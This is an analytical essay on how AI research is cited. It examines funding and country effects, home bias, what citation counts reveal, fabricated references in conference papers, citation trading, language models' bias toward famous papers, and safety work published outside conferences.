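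The three shares also use different thresholds. An industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, a paper with other funding needed 893, and a paper with no recorded funding needed 380. We can estimate the shares at a common threshold of 570 by assuming that high citation counts in every group follow the same power law, with a = 1.5. About 7% of papers with other funding would reach that threshold, and about 1% of papers with no recorded funding. Industry-funded papers would still lead papers with other funding, but by less than two to one. Their lead over papers with no recorded funding would be larger than the published shares suggest.

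The study also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and concludes that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance in citation counts. The share of variance is the square of the correlation:

0.133² = 0.0177, or about 1.8%

The study attributes the correlation to Levene's test, which checks whether groups are equally spread out and does not produce a correlation. It is therefore unclear how Gnewuch and Ruas calculated the figure or turned three types of funding into a scale. Even if 1.8% is right, the gap between the groups is not necessarily trivial. A few papers with thousands of citations produce most of the variance, so funding can account for little of it even though the medians differ by a factor of nine.

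### Who cites industry-funded papers

Gnewuch and Ruas also tested whether AI papers cite industry-funded work more than its share of papers would predict:

citation preference ratio = citations to a group ÷ citations expected from its share of papers

If industry-funded papers made up 10% of all papers and received 20% of the citations, the ratio would be 2. Industry's ratio rose after 2019 and passed 1 by 2021, but papers without recorded funding had a higher ratio until 2022, which seems to conflict with their low median. This is likely because the ratio also covers papers from outside the ten conferences, including much older ones. Scopus only began recording funders in 2013, so many classic papers may count as unfunded. As researchers cite newer work, more of their references will go to papers with funding records, and the ratio for papers without them will fall even if opinions of those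 papers stay the same.

According to the study's title, industry-funded research is more insular. Its share of references to other industry-funded papers is 2 percentage points above the average for the three funding groups. But the other two groups favour their own kind of paper by more than that, so this measure does not support the title.

### Which country gets the credit

Studies differ in how they credit countries for a paper with authors in several of them. Full counting gives each country credit for the whole paper. Fractional counting divides the credit, for example by each country's share of the authors' addresses. Some studies give all the credit to the first author's country.

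Suppose a Chinese team's paper has 10 citations and an American team's paper has 30. A third paper has 100 citations, an American first author, two American addresses and one Chinese address.

| Method | Mean citations, China | Mean citations, US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| Fractional counting | 32.5 | 58 | 25.5 |
| First author's country | 10 | 65 | 55 |

With fractional counting, China has 1⅓ papers and 43⅓ citations, an average of 32.5 per paper. The choice of counting method matters most when joint papers have unusually many citations, as they often do.

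Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses full counting and takes its data from OpenAlex, limited to publications in English. It gives these shares for AI in 2024:

| | Share of publications | Share of citations | Citation share ÷ publication share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 20.6% | 1.2 |
| Europe | 11.1% | 19.5% | 1.8 |
| United States | 7.3% | 12.6% | 1.7 |

China leads on both totals, while Europe and the US have more citations relative to their output. But 39.3% of the publications have no known country, more than twice China's share. If a fifth of those came from the US, the American share of publications would double. The report also doesn't specify whether the citation shares cover citations to papers published in 2024 or all citations made that year. If they cover all citations made that year, many went to older papers, from years when the US had a larger share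 of publications.

Among the 100 most cited AI papers of each year, the US total fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41. These figures use full counting, so a paper with authors in both countries is included in both totals. Because the list covers only the most cited papers, it doesn't show how many citations a typical Chinese or American paper receives.

Database coverage can also distort trends within a country. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) investigated why OpenAlex showed China's English-language output reaching the American level in 2011 and then collapsing by 2016. From 2003 to 2011, between 60% and 70% of the Chinese papers came from CNKI, a national database, but by 2016 OpenAlex had almost stopped adding papers from it. In a sample of CNKI papers that OpenAlex had labelled as English,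 99% were in Chinese.

Papers in Chinese probably receive few citations in a database that covers mostly English-language research. Including them would lower China's average in the earlier years, and dropping them would make the average appear to rise. After 2016, OpenAlex's count of Chinese papers in English closely matches the counts in Web of Science and Scopus, so the problem mainly affects comparisons that include earlier years.

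### Citing compatriots

Researchers everywhere cite work from their own country more often than its share of world research would predict. This home bias matters when comparing subfields because a subfield with many authors in a large, fast-growing country has many potential home citations.

Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured it using 3.75 million articles that 461 leading journals published between 2000 and 2021. They defined a country's home bias as

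home bias = share of its citations that come from home − its share of the world's publications

If a paper's country of origin did not affect who cited it, a country with 15% of the world's publications would supply about 15% of the citations to any country's papers, including its own. Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China, 42.3 percentage points above the share expected from its publications. This home bias was the largest of any country, both overall and in 18 of the 20 fields. US articles received 37.1% of their citations from the US, a home bias of 15.9 points.

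To correct for this, Qiu and colleagues replaced each country's home citations with the number expected from its share of publications. China fell from second to fourth in total citations, behind the US, the UK and Germany. China's average fell from 39.7 citations per paper to 23.0.

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, analyzed about 45 million papers in Web of Science and reached the opposite conclusion. They randomly shuffled which paper cited which, keeping each paper's publication year, number of references and number of citations, then divided the observed home share by the home share in the shuffled data. By this measure, China's home bias was no stronger than that of other major countries, and it was declining.

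Much of the disagreement arises because one study subtracts and the other divides. The expected shares below follow from the home shares and biases that Qiu and colleagues report.

| Country | Home share | Expected share | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 points | 3.8 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 points | 1.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 points | 7.4 |
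| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 points | 15.5 |

China has the largest difference, but its ratio is well below India's and Iran's. The ratio can be very large for a small country, but it cannot exceed 6.7 for a country with 15% of the world's papers. The choice of measure can also reverse a trend. If a country grows from 3% to 20% of world publications while its home share rises from 30% to 60%, its bias appears to grow when measured as a difference (from 27 to 40 points) but to shrink when measured as a ratio (from 10 to 3).

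The difference is more useful for correcting citation counts, because it shows what share of a country's citations exceeds the expected number. But the formula does not explain everything, because China's ratio is still about twice the American one in the data from Qiu and colleagues, which conflicts with the finding that China's bias is no stronger. The studies also use different journals and counting methods. Deng and colleagues use the first author's country, while Qiu and colleagues use fractional counting. The shuffling also accounts more closely for China's rapid growth, because it compares papers from the same years. Qiu and colleagues repeated their analysis for four separate periods to account for growth, and China's bias remained large.

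Neither study shows how many home citations are undeserved. Deng and colleagues point out that if a country leads a field, the best work to cite will often be its own. Their shuffling did not keep citations within fields, so some of the bias they measured may be specialisation. Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to be on the same topic as the cited paper. This suggests that some home citations have little to do with the research, but they did not test why authors make them.

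National incentives are one possible reason. If a government rewards researchers for their citation counts, they can respond by citing themselves and their colleagues more. Deng and colleagues give Italy as an example, where policies based on citation metrics led to an abnormal rise in home citations.

Foreign citations can be biased too. In *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022) found that Chinese chemistry papers receive half as many citations from the US as papers from other countries do, and that a gap of 28% remains after adjusting for the quality of the research. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) found a similar imbalance across disciplines, with China strongly inclined to cite American research and the US hardly inclined to cite Chinese research. A ranking that removes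 China's excess home citations but does not correct for the shortage of American ones may therefore underrate Chinese research.

None of these studies measures home bias at AI conferences. The 461 journals include no conference proceedings, though they do include computer science journals, where China's share of articles rose from 2.4% to 42.5% over the period. Home bias could be weaker at AI conferences if most researchers follow the same few international venues, or stronger if they mainly cite colleagues they meet.

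### Funding and country in the 5G study

Turker and Tan found a recorded funder for 69.3% of the deep-learning papers on 5G and 63.6% of the machine-learning papers. In both groups, funded papers had about twice as many citations per year as the others. If the ratio was exactly two, machine-learning papers averaged 2.59 citations per year with a funder and 1.29 without. The difference in funding rates would then account for

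(0.693 − 0.636) × (2.59 − 1.29) = 0.074

citations per year, or just over half of deep learning's lead of 0.138.

The mix of journals and conferences accounted for about 92% of the same lead. The two explanations together add up to almost one and a half times the lead, so they must overlap. This would happen if journal papers were more likely than conference papers to have a recorded funder.

Venue could explain the whole citation advantage of funded papers. The earlier reconstruction assumed averages of 3.13 citations per year for machine-learning papers in journals and 0.51 for those at conferences. If funding made no difference within either type of venue, funded papers would still average 2.59 if 79% were in journals, and the rest would average 1.29 if 30% were. These shares would require a recorded funder for 82% of the journal papers and 34% of the conference papers, which is quite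 plausible in Web of Science. Turker and Tan's figures therefore fit funding having no effect as well as they fit their claim that it "boosts" citations.

Deep-learning papers had more citations than machine-learning papers among those with a recorded funder, but fewer among those without one. Deep learning may depend more on money for computing, or the unfunded deep-learning papers may have appeared more often at conferences. Turker and Tan do not report funding and venue together, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

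As with venue, whether a study should adjust for funding depends on whether the funding or the choice of method came first. Funding is a confounder if researchers choose deep learning to win grants, and a mediator if they choose deep learning first and then seek money for computing.

China published at least twice as many of the 5G papers as the US, the next largest contributor. Its share of the deep-learning papers was 30% larger, in relative terms, than its share of the machine-learning papers (for example, 39% compared with 30%). Germany, France, Spain and Italy were among the countries with a larger share of the machine-learning papers than of the deep-learning papers.

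In an analysis of arXiv papers that adjusted for other regional characteristics, Klinger and colleagues also found that China specialised in deep learning. They left out papers from multinational companies because they could not assign them to a single place. This probably removed much American deep-learning research and may have exaggerated China's lead.

Country alone is unlikely to explain the citation gap in 5G research. Chinese papers made up 39% of the deep-learning group and 30% of the comparison group. To produce a gap of 0.138, they would have had to average about 1.5 more citations per year than other papers (0.138 ÷ 0.09), a very large advantage when the overall average is just over 2. A smaller advantage could still contribute to the gap. If Chinese papers had fewer citations than others, deep learning's true lead would be larger than it appears. Turker and Tan do not report citations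 by country, so the direction of any country effect is unknown.

### Data that could separate these influences

The easiest improvement would use existing data. Turker and Tan's records include each paper's venue, year, funders and countries, so Turker and Tan could compare funded deep-learning journal papers with funded machine-learning journal papers from the same year, and do the same for Chinese papers alone. But dividing 1,407 deep-learning papers by venue type, funding, Chinese or other authorship and nine publication years gives 72 groups of about 20 papers each. With a standard deviation of 4 citations per year, a group's average would have a standard error of about 0.9, more than six times the gap Turker and Tan want to explain. A regression would use the data more efficiently, but a larger set of papers would help more.

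Other explanations need information that citation databases do not contain or do not record reliably.

| Possible influence | Data needed | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Funders choose strong teams | Grant applications, including rejected ones | Applicants just above and just below the funding threshold |
| Money buys computing power | Computing used for each paper | Similar projects with different amounts of computing |
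| Companies bring visibility | Authors' employers over time | The same researchers before and after joining a company |
| Companies produce shared tools | Labels for papers that introduce software or datasets | The funding gap with and without those papers |
| Researchers cite compatriots | Country of every citing paper | Citations from home, from rival countries and from elsewhere |

Data on authors' employers would also help to correct the "none recorded" group, because researchers could separate company papers from those of university authors without grants. Gnewuch and Ruas collected affiliations as well as acknowledgements, so they could already check how many of their 19,820 papers without a recorded funder came from companies. If many came from well-funded company laboratories, the group's median of 10 citations would be a poor guide to how often unfunded research is cited.

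Data on funding amounts are scarcer. Dalsgaard and colleagues describe UMETRICS, a database that records spending on individual grants, mostly at American universities. It could show whether larger grants lead to more citations in deep learning than in classical machine learning at those universities, but not for Chinese researchers or company staff, who produce much of the work.

Citations from third countries are a useful check on home bias, but they are not neutral. A Brazilian researcher choosing between a Chinese and an American paper has no compatriots to favour, yet researchers in most countries are more likely to cite American work. A safer way to compare subfields would be to take deep-learning and machine-learning papers from the same country and count their home and foreign citations separately. If deep-learning papers led only in home citations, the size and habits of the national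 research community would be a likely explanation. A lead in both would be harder to attribute to home bias.

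## What citation counts say about influence and quality

Even if a study adjusted for age, venue, funding and country and still found that deep-learning papers had more citations than papers on classical methods, it would be unclear what the extra citations meant. People who quote citation counts may want to know about attention, use, intellectual influence or research quality, and counts are much better evidence for some of these than for others.

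| Property | Meaning | Evidence from a high citation count |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Researchers know of the paper and mention it | Strong |
| Use | Researchers work with its software, data or method, or test their own method against it | Fairly strong for very high counts, though many citations involve no use |
| Intellectual influence | The paper changed what researchers believe or work on | Moderate, because authors cite many papers that changed nothing for them |
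| Quality | The work is correct, careful and original | Weak |

A paper can have attention, influence or quality without having the other two. Researchers may cite a flawed paper to correct it, which gives it attention but is not evidence of quality. Influence can also outlast citations. Most people who train neural networks use backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network, without citing the papers that introduced it.

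Gnewuch and Ruas call citations "a key proxy" for a paper's impact, as many studies do. Whether citations reflect impact depends on why authors cite papers.

### What authors use references for

Ratul and colleagues labelled the function of about two million references in their MasterSet collection. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned two of the three labels at a total cost of $619, and software assigned the third by counting mentions.

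| Label | Values | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental baseline | Yes or no | Whether the citing paper tests its method against the cited work, uses its dataset or builds directly on it |
| Relevance | 1 to 5 | How close the cited work is to the citing paper's own task and method |
| Mentions | A count | How often the citing paper refers to the work |

About a quarter of the references were marked as experimental baselines. Authors mentioned 69.2% of references once, 14.9% twice and 15.9% three or more times.

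The number of times a paper mentions a reference is a rough guide to that reference's importance. If 25% of references are baselines and only 15.9% of references have three or more mentions, then over a third of the baselines have only one or two. A paper may name its main dataset once but repeat a minor competitor's name throughout a long table of results.

The other two labels, baseline and relevance, are partly a matter of opinion. Six machine-learning researchers checked a sample of 510 references, and two to six of them labelled each one. Ratul and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.46 for baseline and 0.49 for relevance. Everyone who labelled a reference gave the same baseline answer for 69% of the references, but the same relevance score for only 27%.

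The language model matched the researchers' baseline labels 81.6% of the time, but answering "no" every time would have matched about 75% if the sample resembled the whole collection. The researchers labeled only whether the cited work was a baseline in the experiments, while the model's instructions also covered datasets and core methods. The estimate of a quarter could therefore be quite inaccurate.

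It may also not apply to whole reference lists. Two million references is about 14 per labelled paper, while NeurIPS papers from 2024 averaged 55. Ratul and colleagues probably labelled only references to other papers in their collection. Those papers are more likely than a textbook or a news article to be direct technical predecessors.

### Influence or convention

Citations are evidence of influence when the citing paper uses the cited work as a baseline, dataset or core method. An author who claims to beat a method has to name it, and an experiment on a dataset could not have happened without that dataset. If even 15% of a paper's 1,000 citations are of this kind, 150 later papers depended on it in some way. The papers that authors ranked highly among their own at ICML 2023 went on to receive more citations, so authors also seem to recognise their best work in advance.

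The best evidence on the other side comes from the duplicate papers Larivière and Gingras studied, where the copy in the higher-impact journal averaged nearly twice as many citations as the other copy. Convention and convenience probably matter too. An author who needs support for a familiar statement in an introduction can choose among dozens of papers, and the easiest choice is one that everybody else cites.

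Both arguments can be right, because they mostly concern different references. Prestige has little effect on whether an author cites the dataset used in an experiment, but it can easily determine which of several similar papers the author cites in the introduction. Large differences in citations are therefore better evidence of influence than small ones. A paper with 1,000 citations has almost certainly been more useful to researchers than one with 10, but a subfield that averages 22 citations per paper may have had no more influence than one that averages 20.

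A comparison of subfields could use the MasterSet labels to count only the citations from papers that used the cited work as a baseline, dataset or core method. Random labelling errors would matter little in averages over thousands of references, but a systematic error would be more serious, for example if the model tended to label famous papers as essential.

### Software, datasets, surveys and theory

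Some kinds of paper gain citations more easily than others. Thousands of experiments may use a popular dataset, and Ratul and colleagues' rules give a citing paper's main dataset a relevance score of at least 4.

Software is also cited because papers use it, but the labels capture this less well, since a method that a paper uses but does not compete against does not count as a baseline. A reference to PyTorch could therefore be labelled "no" even if the paper used PyTorch to train its network.

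Surveys are convenient to cite because one reference can stand for a whole body of work. Ratul and colleagues use a general survey, cited as background, as their example of a reference with a relevance of 1. In the Web of Science data on German universities, reviews averaged more than twice as many citations as ordinary articles. A survey may have taught its readers a great deal, but many of its citations reflect discoveries made in the papers it summarises.

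Theory papers have fewer ways to attract citations than dataset papers, because researchers can't run experiments on a theorem as they would on a dataset, and those who build on a proof are mostly other theorists. If a theorem leads to a better algorithm, people who use the algorithm may cite only the paper that introduced the algorithm. A low citation count is therefore weak evidence that a theory paper had little influence.

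Differences in citation counts between kinds of paper can distort a comparison of subfields. One software paper with 20,000 citations would double the mean of a subfield whose 1,000 other papers average 20.

It can also be unclear which subfield a citation should count toward. The scikit-learn library mainly provides classical methods, so a study would probably count its paper as classical machine learning. But deep-learning researchers also use the library to split their data or calculate scores. Some of classical machine learning's citations would then come from the popularity of deep learning. The simplest remedy is to report software, datasets and surveys separately from other papers. Adjusting for document type usually separates only the surveys.

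### Fabricated references

Some references point to papers that do not exist. In January 2026 GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, published an analysis of 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 fabricated references from just over 50 papers. One paper has at least 13, and some of the other fabricated references name "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname" as authors.

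GPTZero has a commercial interest in the problem, and ICLR has hired it to check submissions. But anyone can look up the listed references, and a GPTZero employee checked each one by hand. According to *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026), the NeurIPS board replied that incorrect references in 1.1% of papers do not necessarily invalidate their content. For example, an author may have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference.

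At about 55 references per paper, the 4,841 papers would contain some 266,000 references, so the 100 on the list make up about 0.04%. The true share is higher, because GPTZero found hundreds and published only those 100. In language research, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated reference at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025, including workshops. Half of those papers appeared at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

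The largest estimate of fabricated references comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from arXiv and three other collections. They measured the share of references whose titles they could not find in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or Google Scholar, then subtracted the share from before language models became common to account for ordinary errors. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv. They estimate that there were about 147,000 fabricated references across the four collections in 2025.

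In a much smaller audit, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) found a lower rate, with 13 fabrications (0.14%) among 9,012 references in 50 surveys of language models and generative AI. İlter had earlier reported that 17% of the references in the same surveys could not be traced, mostly because the software that read them from PDFs had damaged many of their identifiers.

The two estimates may be closer than they look. İlter gives a margin of 0.08% to 0.25%, but the true margin is wider because the calculation treats every reference as independent, and 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two surveys. Zhao and colleagues' figure could also include some real works that are hard to find, if authors now cite more blog posts and company documents. Zhao and colleagues tried to filter out such items, but filtering can miss some, as İlter's automatic rules missed 79.

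*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references among about 97 million in biomedicine, or one in 24,000. Their study checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it would have missed fabricated ones without either.

A fabricated reference often adds nothing to any real paper's citation count, but one that resembles a real paper can. One reference on GPTZero's list combines the title of DeepFM, a method for predicting clicks on advertisements, with the authors, year and conference of the paper on Adam, a widely used training algorithm. A database that matches titles would count this as a citation of DeepFM, while one that relies on authors and year might count it as a citation of Adam. İlter also found a reference with invented authors and an altered title but the correct arXiv number, so the right paper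 could still get the citation.

Fabricated references are unlikely to change a comparison of averages. If 1% of all references were fabricated, well above the arXiv estimate, and databases credited every one of them to the same one of two equally cited subfields, that subfield's average would rise by only 2%. Individual researchers could be affected more. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in fabricated references have 58% more citations on average than those named in comparable real references.

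The problem may also shrink. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article on a Russian technology site, Губайловский reports that Stanford researchers found the newest language models hardly ever invent references.

### Citation trading

Authors can also agree to cite one another's papers, or pay for citations. The cited papers are real, so checking that they exist will not reveal these arrangements. A group that trades citations may look much like colleagues who work on the same problem and have good reasons to cite each other.

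There seems to be no reliable estimate of how common citation trading is in machine learning, but it could distort the average citation count of a small subfield. If 100 papers average 10 citations, 20 authors who each arrange 10 extra citations to papers in the subfield would raise its average by 20%. In a subfield of 10,000 papers with the same average, that increase would take 20,000 arranged citations, which would be hard to organise and even harder to hide. Citation trading is therefore unlikely to distort the average of a large subfield much, but it can still distort an author's h-index or a ranking of individual papers.

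### Language models that suggest references

Language models can also shift citations toward papers that are already highly cited. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2024) took 166 machine-learning papers from AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, replaced the citations in their introductions with numbers, and asked GPT-4 to suggest a reference for each number. About 64% of the suggested references existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references.

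Part of this gap could arise if GPT-4 produces real references more often where the author had cited a famous paper. Algaba and colleagues therefore compared each real suggestion only with the reference it replaced, and the median was still 1,257 citations higher. The tendency toward highly cited papers also remained after they adjusted for year, venue, title length and number of authors.

*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) is consistent with this. The models it tested tended to recommend highly cited papers over less cited ones, although their recommendations had fewer citations than the important literature. Important papers usually have very high counts, so a model can recommend papers with fewer citations than these and still favour famous work over the ordinary papers that fill most reference lists.

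GPT-4 had to rely on its memory in this experiment, and famous papers appear more often in the text that models learn from. A current model that searches a database can also find obscure papers, so the bias may now be smaller, unless the search ranks results by citations.

Zhao and colleagues studied the real references in papers that also contained a fabricated one, assuming that a language model had suggested many of them. These references were more skewed towards prominent authors than those in similar papers, which is some evidence that language models tend to suggest well-known researchers' work. However, the last authors on the arXiv papers with fabrications had published 62% fewer earlier papers, and inexperienced researchers may cite famous names even without a model's help.

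This bias is more likely than fabrication to affect a comparison of subfields, because it can change where a large number of real citations go. Take two subfields with 1,000 papers each and an average of 20 citations per paper. Suppose that language models move 5% of each subfield's citations from ordinary papers to famous ones, and that 80% of the moved citations go to famous papers in the first subfield. The averages become 20.6 and 19.4, a gap of 6%, although the papers themselves haven't changed. That is about as large as deep learning's lead in the 5G study. The medians would probably fall in both subfields. Nobody knows what share of references language models now choose, so the real effect could be much smaller or larger.

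### Work published outside conferences and journals

Some influential research never appears at a conference or in a journal. Gnewuch and Ruas note that OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral publish mostly through their own channels. They also found that the share of industry-funded papers at ten AI conferences fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. They suggest that large companies may be moving their work elsewhere, though two years of decline is weak evidence for that.

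In İlter's audit of 50 surveys, 340 of the 9,281 references (3.7%) were to web pages, software, datasets, theses, blog posts, company reports or model cards (documents that describe a model and its limits). The figure excludes technical reports on arXiv because İlter could check them like any other preprint.

The gap matters especially for AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm, and for interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. For example, Anthropic published the well-known 2021 interpretability paper "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" on a website instead of at a conference. Google Scholar may index such a page, but a database built from DOIs or proceedings will not.

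Including work published on websites can raise or lower a subfield's average citation count. Suppose 100 safety papers at conferences average 20 citations. Adding 10 company reports that average 200 would raise the mean to 36. Adding another 500 uncited blog posts would then lower it to under 7. A study that includes websites needs a rule for which pages count as research, and that rule could easily determine the result.

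*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of the safety literature, analysed the abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of these papers, 76.5% came from machine-learning conferences, 21.1% from language conferences, and 2.5% from conferences on ethics and society. This method is a good way to measure how much conference research concerns safety, but it misses company reports, research published on websites, and preprints that never appeared at one of the ten conferences.

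*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) began with lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed unsuitable papers from those that matched at least one keyword, which left 6,442. Safety papers without any of the keywords never reached the model, so it could not recover them. The researchers took the keywords from established surveys, so papers on new topics with new vocabulary are the most likely to be missing.

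The choice of papers also affects what the field appears to be about. Prominent terms in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), another literature review, include "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore", because it covers many papers on safe reinforcement learning, or training systems by trial and error without dangerous behaviour. A collection that included company websites might give more weight to interpretability. Researchers could find much of the missing work by searching the reference lists of published safety papers for web pages and reports, as İlter did for surveys. They could then count how many papers cite each one.
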